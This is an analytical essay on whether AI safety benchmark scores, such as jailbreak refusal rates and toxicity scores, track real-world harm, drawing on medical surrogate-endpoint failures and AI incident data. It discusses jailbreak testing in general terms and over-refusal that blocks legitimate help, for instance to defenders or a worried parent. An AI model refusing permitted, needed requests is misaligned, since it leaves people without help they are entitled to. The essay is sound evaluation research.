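# Validating refusal and toxicity scores as surrogates for reduced real-world harm

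## Safety scores and the harms they stand for

Companies that build large language models test each new model for safety before release and publish the results, usually in a document called a system card. These cards and the research behind them often report refusal rates and toxicity scores. A refusal rate is the share of test requests, usually harmful ones, that a model declines. A toxicity score is a classifier's rating of how abusive, hateful or offensive a text is. Both measure text that a model produced in a test, but most readers want to know whether fewer people will come to harm, and they tend to treat the numbers as an answer.

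OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety update published on September 1, two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, makes a typical claim. In cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The failure rate therefore fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. We can't conclude from this that hackers with access to Astra will do a fifth of the damage, or even that they will do less than they would with Sol.

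*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing down what someone claims and what the test measured, then checking whether the two match. Its main example is about capability. A high score on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not that it reasons like a graduate in general. Similarly, the Astra figure is good evidence that Astra refuses more of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts than Sol does, but any claim about losses from hacking needs a different kind of evidence.

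### How the tests work

To run a refusal benchmark, testers assemble prompts that a safe model should decline, such as requests for malware, and give each one to the model being tested. A judge model, either a second language model or a classifier, then labels each response as safe, unsafe, refused or toxic. The score is the percentage of responses with the desired label.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes the benchmark AIR 2024 as a case study. The benchmark's makers drew its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and people reviewed them. The judge, GPT-4o, gives 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 1 for a refusal, and the refusal rate counts only the 1s. The makers also compared the judge's labels with human ones and found a Cohen's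 kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This strong agreement shows that the judge classifies responses much as people do, but neither set of labels measures what anyone would have done with the responses.

Developers measure safety in different ways in their own tests. OpenAI's judge, which it calls an autograder, checks whether a response is "not unsafe", so both refusals and harmless, helpful answers pass. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI also tests for over-refusal, which means declining a request that is harmless or that deserved help. Without this test, a model that declined everything would look perfect. Anthropic also pairs the two measures, and described its Claude Opus 5 model as combining high rates of harmless responses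 with few refusals of benign requests.

Safety scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts. OpenAI built its current benchmarks around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. For one set of jailbreak tests, it used attacker models instructed to break past GPT models, and it expects those older models to score poorly as a result. A comparison on such prompts favors the new model because the testers looked for weaknesses only in the old ones. OpenAI took half of the jailbreak prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. This guards against rewarding a model that has only learned to resist familiar attacks, but it leaves the older models at a disadvantage.

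A toxicity score comes from a classifier trained on texts that human raters have labeled. The classifier returns a number, commonly between 0 and 1, that roughly estimates the likelihood that a rater would call the text toxic. Testers give the language model text to continue or questions to answer, run the classifier on each output, and report the average score or the share of outputs above some cutoff. An average of 0.48 therefore predicts raters' opinions of the outputs and does not measure harm to anyone.

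### The chain from score to harm

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters, because it is quicker, cheaper or easier to observe. That outcome is called the target outcome, and here it is a harm to people. The intervention is the change whose effect researchers want to measure, such as a new model, new safety training or a new filter. Doctors are wary of surrogates because some drugs have killed patients even though they improved the surrogate.

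In OpenAI's example the intervention is the move from Sol to Astra, the surrogate is the refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks, and a reasonable target outcome is the damage that hackers do. The inference from one to the other has four links:

1. The score is sound. In the tests that the judge model marked as refusals, Astra really did withhold useful help.
2. The behavior rate falls. This is how often a deployed model gives a given kind of bad response in real use, with real users and the company's other safeguards around it.
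3. The change in behavior alters what people do or suffer. Some would-be attackers give up, or do less damage than they would have done.
4. Net harm in the world falls, after one subtracts the attackers who switched to a different model (displacement) and the harm that the safeguards themselves caused.

Each link can hold while the next one fails, so each needs its own test. The order of the tests also matters, because there is little point in asking whether a drop in bad responses protected anyone before establishing that the drop occurred.

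Developers' own documents already include cases in which a model's safety scores and its behavior diverge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol scored 0.945 for "not unsafe" responses in difficult self-harm conversations, which is higher than GPT-5.5's 0.917 but lower than GPT-5.4's 0.987. The score for sexual content rose slightly, from 0.944 to 0.948. OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model to forecast its behavior in ordinary use. It predicted about the same overall rate of violations as before, but an increase in the rate for sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%.

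A month later, by contrast, a worse score seems to have been a false alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August versions of the models, includes a test in which simulated users hold long conversations about self-harm. The new Sol scored 0.901, well below the 0.967 of the model it replaced in ChatGPT. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm when it tried the new model online, and said it would investigate the mismatch.

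Part of the gap arises because many tests examine a bare model rather than the product people use. OpenAI runs its difficult-prompt benchmarks without system-level safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Its handling of harmful requests improved on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions.

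Even if real behavior matches the test exactly, a fivefold drop in failures per request can mean a much smaller drop in the number of persistent attackers who succeed, because a refusal stops only one attempt and they can try again. If every attempt were independent and were refused at the rates in the Astra announcement, a person who tried ten times would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.59¹⁰ (99.5%) on Sol and 1 − 0.915¹⁰ (59%) on Astra. After thirty tries, the figure for Astra would be 93%. These numbers are only illustrative, since real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has classifiers and account monitoring that may cut a series short.

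The damage from each failure can change as well. A rough formula for the harm that flows through a model is

harm = N × (1 − r) × d,

where N is the number of harmful requests, r is the refusal rate in real use and d is the average damage from a request that the model fulfills. If r rises from 0.59 to 0.915, harm falls only if N × d grows by a factor of less than about 4.8. That condition is not trivial here. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity, and in tests it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Yu and colleagues make the general point by comparing GPT-5 with GPT-2. The old model cannot design a weapon, whatever it refuses, so a stronger model may be the more dangerous of the two even with better manners.

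Safeguards also have drawbacks that a refusal rate doesn't measure. OpenAI expects its protections for Astra to slow or stop some legitimate work at first, including defensive security work. If the model refuses to help a defender, the defender may leave a flaw unfixed that someone else could find.

### What a survey of 210 benchmarks found

Yu and colleagues examined how well existing tests can support claims about harm. Their scoping review, a type of study that maps a field without pooling results into one estimate, classified 210 AI safety benchmarks by the risks they cover, how they quantify those risks and how they connect their measurements to the real world.

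Of the 210 safety tests, 170 (81%) cover only predefined risks, typically with fixed triggers such as a standard list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 are designed to find new versions of well-understood risks. Five cover problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but that safety tests tend to neglect, and two are designed to find failures that nobody had foreseen. A high refusal rate therefore usually means that a model declines the requests its testers thought of.

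The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) reduce safety to pass or fail, so an insult counts the same as a working recipe for a poison. Safety engineers define risk by how likely a bad event is and how severe it would be. A pass rate omits severity, and it measures how often a model fails only on the test prompts, which may not resemble what users ask. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Most of the benchmarks (143, or 68%) rely on single exchanges, although much real use consists of long conversations.

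Toxicity scores also have a problem of scale. Yu and colleagues note that roughly halving the score, from 0.48 to 0.23, need not halve users' exposure to harm. No one has tied the toxicity scale to anything like a thermometer's fixed physical reference points, such as the freezing point of water. If a few vicious messages cause most of the harm, a developer could halve the average score by making thousands of mildly rude ones more polite, while barely reducing the harm.

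The paper describes safety scores as a proxy of a proxy. Researchers first turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of scenarios, then turn the model's responses to those scenarios into a number, and part of the idea can be lost at each step. Only 79 benchmarks (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

These counts are damaging, but they only tally design features, and they give an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every major developer uses. They show that most benchmark makers have not established a link to harm, but a link could still exist. Even a crude pass-or-fail score could track harm quite well, and only a comparison with data on harm would settle whether it does.

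### Why developers use surrogates anyway

Such data are hard to get, partly because measuring changes in rare outcomes requires very large samples. To detect the difference between the self-harm scores of 0.917 and 0.945, a tester needs about 1,300 prompts per model, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power). OpenAI forecast that disallowed responses on mental health in real use would fall from about 3 to about 2 in every 10,000 conversation turns. Detecting that change takes roughly 390,000 turns per model. If one such response in a thousand led to an injury, detecting the change in injuries would take about 390 million turns, and someone would have to find out what happened to the users afterwards.

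Harm is also discovered late and is hard to trace to a particular model. A company may discover a break-in months later, and its investigators may never learn whether the intruder used a language model, let alone which one. By then the developer has often replaced the model involved. Developers can run a refusal test before release, however, without exposing anyone to the danger it measures.

A reasonable mechanism also connects these scores to reduced harm. When a model refuses to write malware, anyone who wants it must spend more effort or go elsewhere, which will deter some people.

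Early scores also let developers act. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on a later OpenAI system card, describes one such case. OpenAI found that its new models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which partly restored their resistance. Counts of victims would have revealed the weakness only after people had been harmed.

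## How surrogate endpoints have misled medicine

Heart doctors in the 1980s had similar reasons for trusting a surrogate. It was quick to measure, it predicted death, and a plausible mechanism explained why. They prescribed drugs based on it for years before a trial showed that the drugs were killing patients.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack go on to have ventricular premature beats, which are extra heartbeats out of step with the normal rhythm. Mike Lauer, a deputy director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes how doctors came to treat these extra beats in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). A large body of research had shown that survivors with many extra beats had an unusually high risk of sudden death, in which the heart stops pumping because its electrical activity becomes chaotic.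 Drugs called antiarrhythmics suppressed the extra beats, so doctors concluded that the drugs must also prevent sudden deaths and wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions.

According to the trial's official record, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8% to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, about half of them suddenly. Earlier trials of antiarrhythmics had shown no significant benefit, except for beta-blockers, which also have other effects. But most of those trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, and some may have used the wrong drugs or doses, so believers in the theory could attribute the results to these flaws. Many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical because they considered it obvious that the drugs worked.

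The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first ran a pilot study with 500 patients, which showed that researchers could recruit such people and adjust their doses but was too small to detect an effect on deaths. The full trial began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centers. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six premature beats an hour on a portable monitor, and had mild or no symptoms from their arrhythmia. Their average age was 61, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

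Before assigning anyone at random, the doctors gave each patient the real drugs and checked with the monitor whether the extra beats went away. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the 2,309 patients who started this screening (75%) responded to one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine), and only these responders entered the randomized trial. The screening gave the theory its best chance, because a drug had already improved the surrogate in every participant. Bad results among the treated patients could therefore not be blamed on the drugs failing to suppress the beats.

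The trial's planners were looking mainly for evidence of benefit. DeMets notes in the lecture slides *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that they set a statistical boundary for stopping the trial early if the drugs showed a benefit, but only an advisory one for harm. In April 1989 they stopped the encainide and flecainide arms because too many patients were dying.

The CAST investigators published their final counts in 1991. Of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide, 63 died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study*.

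| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the encainide comparison | 432 | 425 |
| Patients in the flecainide comparison | 323 | 318 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Most of the others were among patients who had another heart attack and went into shock (11 on the drugs, 3 on placebo).

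Doctors would have struggled to notice the extra deaths in their own practices. A doctor with 20 such patients would have seen about one extra death in ten months, among people already at high risk. Fainting, heart failure and nonfatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so doctors could not have used these milder problems as a warning either. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people. The organizers continued the moricizine arm until August 1991, when they stopped it too because of excess deaths.

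The result does not show that these drugs harm everyone who takes them. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have since applied the result beyond the trial, to kinds of heart disease it never covered. Trying to prevent fatal arrhythmias was not a mistake either. Lauer points out that implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a lethal rhythm, saved lives in later trials.

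### Torcetrapib and statins

No one had properly tested the premature beats as a surrogate. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, which helps to clog arteries, had a much better record. In 14 randomized statin trials with 90,056 participants, deaths from any cause fell by 12% for each drop of 1 millimole per liter in LDL.

Torcetrapib, a newer drug, blocked a protein that helps move cholesterol between particles in the blood. It lowered LDL and sharply raised high-density lipoprotein (HDL), the so-called good cholesterol. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) describes the trial that tested whether the drug protected patients. Researchers gave a statin to 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease and added torcetrapib for a randomly chosen half.

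After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25%. LDL fell by about 0.58 millimoles per liter more than in the comparison group. That difference alone would have meant about 7% fewer deaths if the statin ratio had held. The researchers had planned to follow patients for four and a half years, but they stopped the trial after a median of 550 days because patients on torcetrapib were doing worse. Among them, 6.2% had a major cardiovascular event and 1.2% died, compared with 5.0% and 0.8% in the comparison group. After adjusting for time in the trial, the risk of death was 58% higher with torcetrapib.

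Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Patients with larger increases in blood pressure died less often (0.9%) than the rest (1.5%), so the obvious explanation, higher blood pressure, may not account for the extra deaths. Deaths from causes outside the heart and blood vessels also doubled, from 20 to 40. The cause is still uncertain, and a cholesterol test would not have revealed the danger. An early sign of a problem was that torcetrapib had improved cholesterol readings in a previous trial without slowing the disease in the arteries.

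Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, note that several trials raised HDL without reducing heart disease, while LDL remains an accepted surrogate. But lowering LDL does not guarantee a benefit either. Torcetrapib lowered LDL as well as raising HDL, and it did not protect the patients who took it.

Other drugs that block the same protein had different results. According to *The importance of LDL-C lowering in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease prevention*, evacetrapib failed in its trial, while anacetrapib had a benefit consistent with its effect on LDL. For this reason, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, warn that a surrogate that works for one drug may not work for another class, or even another drug in the same class. The same caution applies to AI safeguards.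 Evidence that refusals taught through training reduce harm would not establish that refusals from an added filter do too.

### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets sorted such failures into four causal diagrams in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). In the ideal case, the disease harms the patient only through the surrogate and the treatment works only by changing the surrogate, so any improvement in the surrogate carries through to the patient. Each diagram departs from this ideal at a different point. Fleming later explained the diagrams with medical cases, recorded in the National Academies' *Presentation by Thomas Fleming*. The AI counterparts here are hypothetical analogies.

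**The surrogate is off the causal path.** Pregnant women with HIV who have more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are less likely to pass the virus to their babies. Fleming said that raising the mother's count late in pregnancy with interleukin-2, an immune-system protein, has no effect on transmission, because the count is a sign of her condition and not part of the mechanism. Similarly, suppose apps with ruder chatbots also have more harassment between users because their owners neglect moderation in general. Retraining the chatbot would improve its toxicity score without reducing the harassment.

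**The intervention affects only one of several paths.** Some hospital patients carry gut bacteria that resist the antibiotic vancomycin and can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers wanted to measure whether a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut instead. But the bacteria also live in places such as the skin, and may still reach the blood from there after the gut is cleared. Similarly, a model could score well on refusal by declining every open request to write a scam, but fraudsters would still get what they need by asking it for a polite email about an overdue invoice.

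**The surrogate does not measure the path through which the intervention works.** This makes an effective treatment look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers considered testing the drug gamma-interferon by measuring bacterial killing, which would have spared half the children a year of placebo injections. Instead, they counted infections, which fell by 70% while bacterial killing did not change. Similarly, if an AI developer started banning accounts that repeatedly seek help with attacks, the model's refusal rate would stay the same even if the bans prevented a lot of damage.

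**The intervention has effects of its own outside the surrogate.** Fleming put the arrhythmia drugs in this group. Ellenberg (1993) gives an older example in *Surrogate endpoints*. High doses of the hormone drug diethylstilbestrol shrank prostate tumors and delayed the disease, but patients on a low dose or a placebo lived longer, almost certainly because the drug damaged the heart. Similarly, safety training could make a language model decline more questions about poisons. Its refusal rate would improve, but a parent asking whether the pills a toddler has just swallowed are dangerous could lose critical time.

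One intervention can fail in several of these ways at once, and its effects can also cancel out. Fleming warned that a treatment might reduce heart attacks by exactly the amount the surrogate predicts and still have large good and bad effects that the surrogate misses. A trial would show only the net effect, so it would not reveal that the prediction was right partly by luck, and the same surrogate might not predict the next treatment's effect.

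The diagrams show which failures to look for, but not how likely each one is. Fleming thought it almost impossible to understand a complex chronic disease well enough to rule out all of these failures by reasoning. He recommended pooling many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

### The surrogate paradox

In the arrhythmia trial the drugs improved the surrogate, a better surrogate went with longer life, and the drugs still shortened lives. Statisticians call this combination the surrogate paradox. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways in which it can arise:

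- The treatment has a direct harmful effect that outweighs the benefit it brings through the surrogate.
- Something else, such as a patient's general health, influences both the surrogate and the outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate in some people and changes the outcome in different people.

A trial in patients with kidney failure shows how misleading a strong correlation can be. These patients often have a low hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. Standard doses of the drug Epogen raise it partway to normal, and researchers tested whether a high dose that raised it fully would prevent deaths. According to the National Academies account, patients with a hematocrit ten points higher had a 30% lower risk of death, whichever dose they took. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly ten points, so one would have expected at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, the death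 rate was 30% higher than on the standard dose. Fleming attributed the extra deaths to effects that hematocrit did not capture, probably including blood clots.

Randomization does not protect against this mistake. The researchers randomized each patient's dose, but not the hematocrit the patient reached. Patients who were healthier to begin with may have responded better to the drug and lived longer, which would produce a strong correlation between hematocrit and survival even if a higher hematocrit did not help them.

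The correlation among patients is an individual-level association, or how closely the surrogate and the target outcome are related in the same patients. To predict a new treatment's effect on the target outcome, researchers need a trial-level association, or how well the effects of many interventions on the surrogate predict their effects on the target outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a 2022 article on cancer trials, notes that proposed surrogates usually pass validation at the individual level but do so much less often at the trial level.

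Patients whose tumors shrink on checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumors, live longer than patients whose tumors don't. But DeMets and colleagues cite a review of randomized trials in which the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89).

Even a perfect trial-level correlation would leave room for the paradox. Suppose that in every past trial the number of lives saved per 1,000 patients was

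lives saved = 0.5 × (improvement in the surrogate, in points) − 2.

The correlation is 1, yet a drug that improves the surrogate by three points causes 0.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. A drug must improve the surrogate by more than four points to save lives. A correlation measures how closely the trials follow a line but does not measure where that line crosses zero. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues make the same point with simulated sets of trials. In one set, the correlation is very strong, but the effects are small and some risk of the paradox remains. The paradox is practically impossible in another set, despite a weak correlation, because the treatments help so much on both measures.

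### How good the evidence is for accepted surrogates

Famous failures are a poor guide to how surrogates perform in general, because people retell the cases that went wrong. Ellenberg gives blood pressure as an example of a well-supported surrogate. Trials had shown so clearly that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes that makers of new blood pressure drugs no longer had to show this for each drug.

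Joshua Wallach and colleagues studied a broader set of surrogates in *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a table of surrogates that drug companies can use as the main measure in trials for approval. The researchers took 37 of these, for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, and searched for meta-analyses (studies that pool several trials) that compared treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on clinical outcomes.

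For 22 of the 37 surrogates (59%), they found none. In *Study*, a news report on the paper, Craven (2024) adds that 17 of these were used in trials for traditional approval, not just accelerated approval. One would expect the link to be established already for traditional approval.

The 54 meta-analyses of the other 15 surrogates examined 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. For 59 pairings, they reported how strongly treatment effects on the surrogate correlated with treatment effects on the outcome. Wallach's team called a correlation high if it was at least 0.85, the level at which differences in the surrogate effect account for about 72% of the variation in the outcome effect. Only 10 of the 59 pairings (17%) reached that level, although a pairing needed just one high estimate to count. The meta-analyses reported only other statistics, such as slopes, for the remaining 50 pairings,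 26 of which had at least one statistically significant result.

These figures count surrogates with weak or missing evidence, not surrogates that have been shown to fail. A surrogate without a meta-analysis may still be sound, and the FDA may have seen unpublished data. Joseph Ross, the paper's senior author, told Craven that some of the surrogates are strong, including a breathing test for chronic lung disease and protein in the urine for one group of kidney diseases. Still, the published evidence for most of these surrogates is weak or missing, even though medicine has studied this problem for decades and half of the meta-analyses that Wallach's team found drew on at least 18 trials and about 90,000 patients.

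Surrogates also tend to be most reliable when they save the least time. As Fleming put it, they "tend to work best where you need them the least". In one form of colon cancer, a meta-analysis of 18 trials found that the more a treatment delayed or prevented the cancer's return, the more it improved survival. But the cancer returns close to the time of death, so measuring its return instead of survival saves little time.

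### Where the analogy with medicine is weak

Fleming and DeMets's diagrams apply to language models as well as to drugs, because nothing in them depends on biology. The comparison is weaker in other ways, mainly because people choose how to use a model and adapt to its safeguards, whereas a drug acts on a body. Someone whose request for malware fails can reword it or divide it into harmless-looking parts, then publish whatever worked for others to copy. Bacteria and tumors also become resistant to drugs, but not deliberately. A link between refusals and harm could therefore hold when researchers measure it and disappear once attackers have adjusted.

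This matters most for deliberate misuse. The comparison with a patient is closer for a distressed person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot, because that person is usually not trying to defeat its safeguards.

Refusal scores are also further from the outcome than the surrogates in these trials were. The heart monitor recorded the same patients whose deaths the investigators later counted. A refusal benchmark doesn't measure the people who might be harmed, so it is more like a laboratory test of a drug than a reading from a patient who takes it. The behavior rate is a closer equivalent of the heart monitor.

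In a drug trial, the drug benefits or harms the person who takes it. But when a model helps a fraudster, the victim may never have used the model. Researchers who randomly gave some users a stricter model and measured those users' welfare would miss most of that harm.

Drugs also stay the same for long enough to study. A flecainide tablet from 1989 contained the same compound as one from 1987, so researchers could combine results from different years. New language models can arrive within weeks of the last, as Astra did after the August versions of GPT-5.6. A new model can differ from the old one in abilities, manner and refusals at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the amount of harm.

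In other ways AI developers have an easier task than doctors. They can randomly assign users to two versions of a model, examine the conversations and withdraw the worse version within days, whereas the arrhythmia researchers needed seven years from the start of their pilot study to get an answer. Some scores also measure something close to the harm. If a chatbot insults a user, the text itself does the damage, so a toxicity score based on real conversations is much closer to the harm than an extra heartbeat is to a death.

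## Choosing the harm outcome and finding data on it

Readers can't check a developer's claim that a new model is safer until they know which harm should fall, for whom, and compared with what. Many doctors now avoid similar vagueness in questions about treatments by specifying four parts: the patient or problem, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this format to AI. Its question is how many harmful events occur in a given period among the people or conversations that face a given risk. This is enough to track a harm over time, but it leaves out the intervention and the comparison, which any claim about a safer model needs.

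### Turning "safer" into a testable claim

A testable claim has five parts: intervention, comparison, population, target outcome and period. The table gives a hypothetical claim for each of three harms. Each claim is that the target outcome becomes less common or less costly.

| | Self-harm among users | Harassment of other people | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A chatbot company makes a new model its default | The company adds a filter against abusive text about real people | A developer releases a stronger model with cyber safeguards |
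| Comparison | The old default model | The same chatbot without the filter | The same model without the safeguards |
| Population | Adults in the US who use the chatbot | Members of a large online forum, whether or not they use the chatbot | US companies and hospitals |
| Target outcome | Hospital treatment or death from self-harm | Members who stop posting because of abuse | Money lost to break-ins |
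| Period | Six months | Three months | One year |

Whether Astra appears to reduce harm can depend on what it is compared with. With its safeguards, Astra may do less damage than it would without them, but more than the weaker Sol. The comparison with Astra without safeguards matters to a developer deciding whether the safeguards are worth having, while the comparison with Sol matters to anyone deciding whether to release Astra at all.

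The population differs because users are the likely victims only in the self-harm example. A short period gives a quick answer but favors a safeguard that attackers need a few weeks to get around.

### How close to the injury to measure

Each of these harms develops in stages, and researchers can count events at any of them.

| | Self-harm | Harassment | Fraud or hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversation | A classifier detects signs of suicidal planning | A classifier detects a request for abuse aimed at someone | A classifier detects a request for a scam or malware |
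| Exposure | The user gets a reply that encourages self-harm | The user gets the abusive text | The user gets help that works |
| Act | The user attempts self-harm | The user sends the text to the target | The user attempts the crime |
| Injury or loss | The user needs treatment or dies | The target suffers fear or distress, or withdraws | The victim loses money, data or service |

For self-harm, a company can count flagged conversations immediately and at little cost, but the count mainly measures distress users already had. It might even rise after an improvement, if people confide more in a model that responds well. Exposure, the number of bad replies users receive, is closer to what safety training changes, but some users ignore a bad reply and others come to harm despite a good one. Suicide attempts matter in themselves and outnumber deaths, but the company can't observe most of them.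 Hospital treatment and death leave little doubt that harm occurred, but they are rare, and a chatbot's part in them is hard to establish.

For harassment, the first two stages appear in the chatbot company's logs, but the act usually takes place on another company's platform. That platform can count abusive posts but often can't tell which ones a model wrote. Measuring only the act is less of a limitation for harassment than for other harms, because a target who reads a threat has already suffered some of the injury, though researchers would have to ask the target how much.

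Flagged requests are especially ambiguous in hacking, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. At the exposure stage, testers can check whether the code a model wrote works, but not what the user will do with it. Attempted crimes would be a better measure, but nobody can count them because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, attackers don't declare themselves and failed attacks go unreported. Victims care most about financial losses, but a few huge break-ins can dominate a year's total, so a fall from one year to the next may be due to chance.

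### What the available data count

**Incident databases.** Volunteers fill the AI Incident Database mostly with news stories. The OECD runs a similar monitor that uses language models to sort news articles. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the two contained 1,460 and 9,218 incidents, respectively, in 2026. An event is recorded only if someone notices it, recognizes that AI played a part and tells others. Usually, a journalist must also write about it. As of July 2025, "AI incident" had no agreed definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), and some counts include near misses.

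Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such a database against better records. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the monthly number of these collisions with the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was 0.123. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised it to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant. The paper also used each source to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion", and the two sets of labels agreed little more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.062).

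Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also covers incidents outside California and cars with a human supervisor. Even so, a database built on news will probably record harm that follows a private conversation less reliably than it records crashes on public streets.

The measured growth in harm can also depend on the database and on whether researchers count entries or conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the number of conversations those entries implied rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other an assessment of harmful chatbot personas.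 The OECD monitor had one case in 2024 and three in 2025 after the team removed duplicates and general stories, so an analyst could use much the same news to report that harm had tripled or that it had grown at least 5,000-fold.

Incident counts are also unreliable for comparing companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that media coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that public interest in AI inflates the counts, while incidents may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. Counts could therefore fall because of reduced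 coverage, even if harm has not decreased.

**Developers' misuse reports.** Mengesha and colleagues cite data from Anthropic on 793 confirmed "threat actors" who broke its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor sought help with about 15 hacking techniques. Such reports show what attackers tried to do, but they include only the attackers a company caught. The count would rise if Anthropic hired more investigators and fall if attackers moved to models that nobody monitors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also notes that these reports include harms the company prevented. If a new model refused more requests, the number of reported attackers could rise or fall.

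**OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning.** *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, so this share would be about 1.3 million people a week. Unlike the incident databases, the estimate has a denominator, the number of active users. But it counts people who have such conversations, not injuries, and many of these people would presumably have felt the same without ChatGPT.

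Counting harm with a classifier is also unreliable, because classifiers raise many false alarms when they look for something rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. In every 10,000 messages, it will flag about 14.5, of which only 4.5 are real. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the number of flags drops by about a third, although users' behavior has not changed. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can matter a great deal and that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

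Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's data to estimate that, across all chatbots in the US, conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They also estimate that the number of these conversations with bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the share fell from 60% to 33%.

The researchers took the shares of bad responses in this trend from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, and OpenAI says that error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use. The trend reflects real harm only if test scores carry over to real conversations, so researchers can't use it to check whether they do or to show that better models reduced harm.

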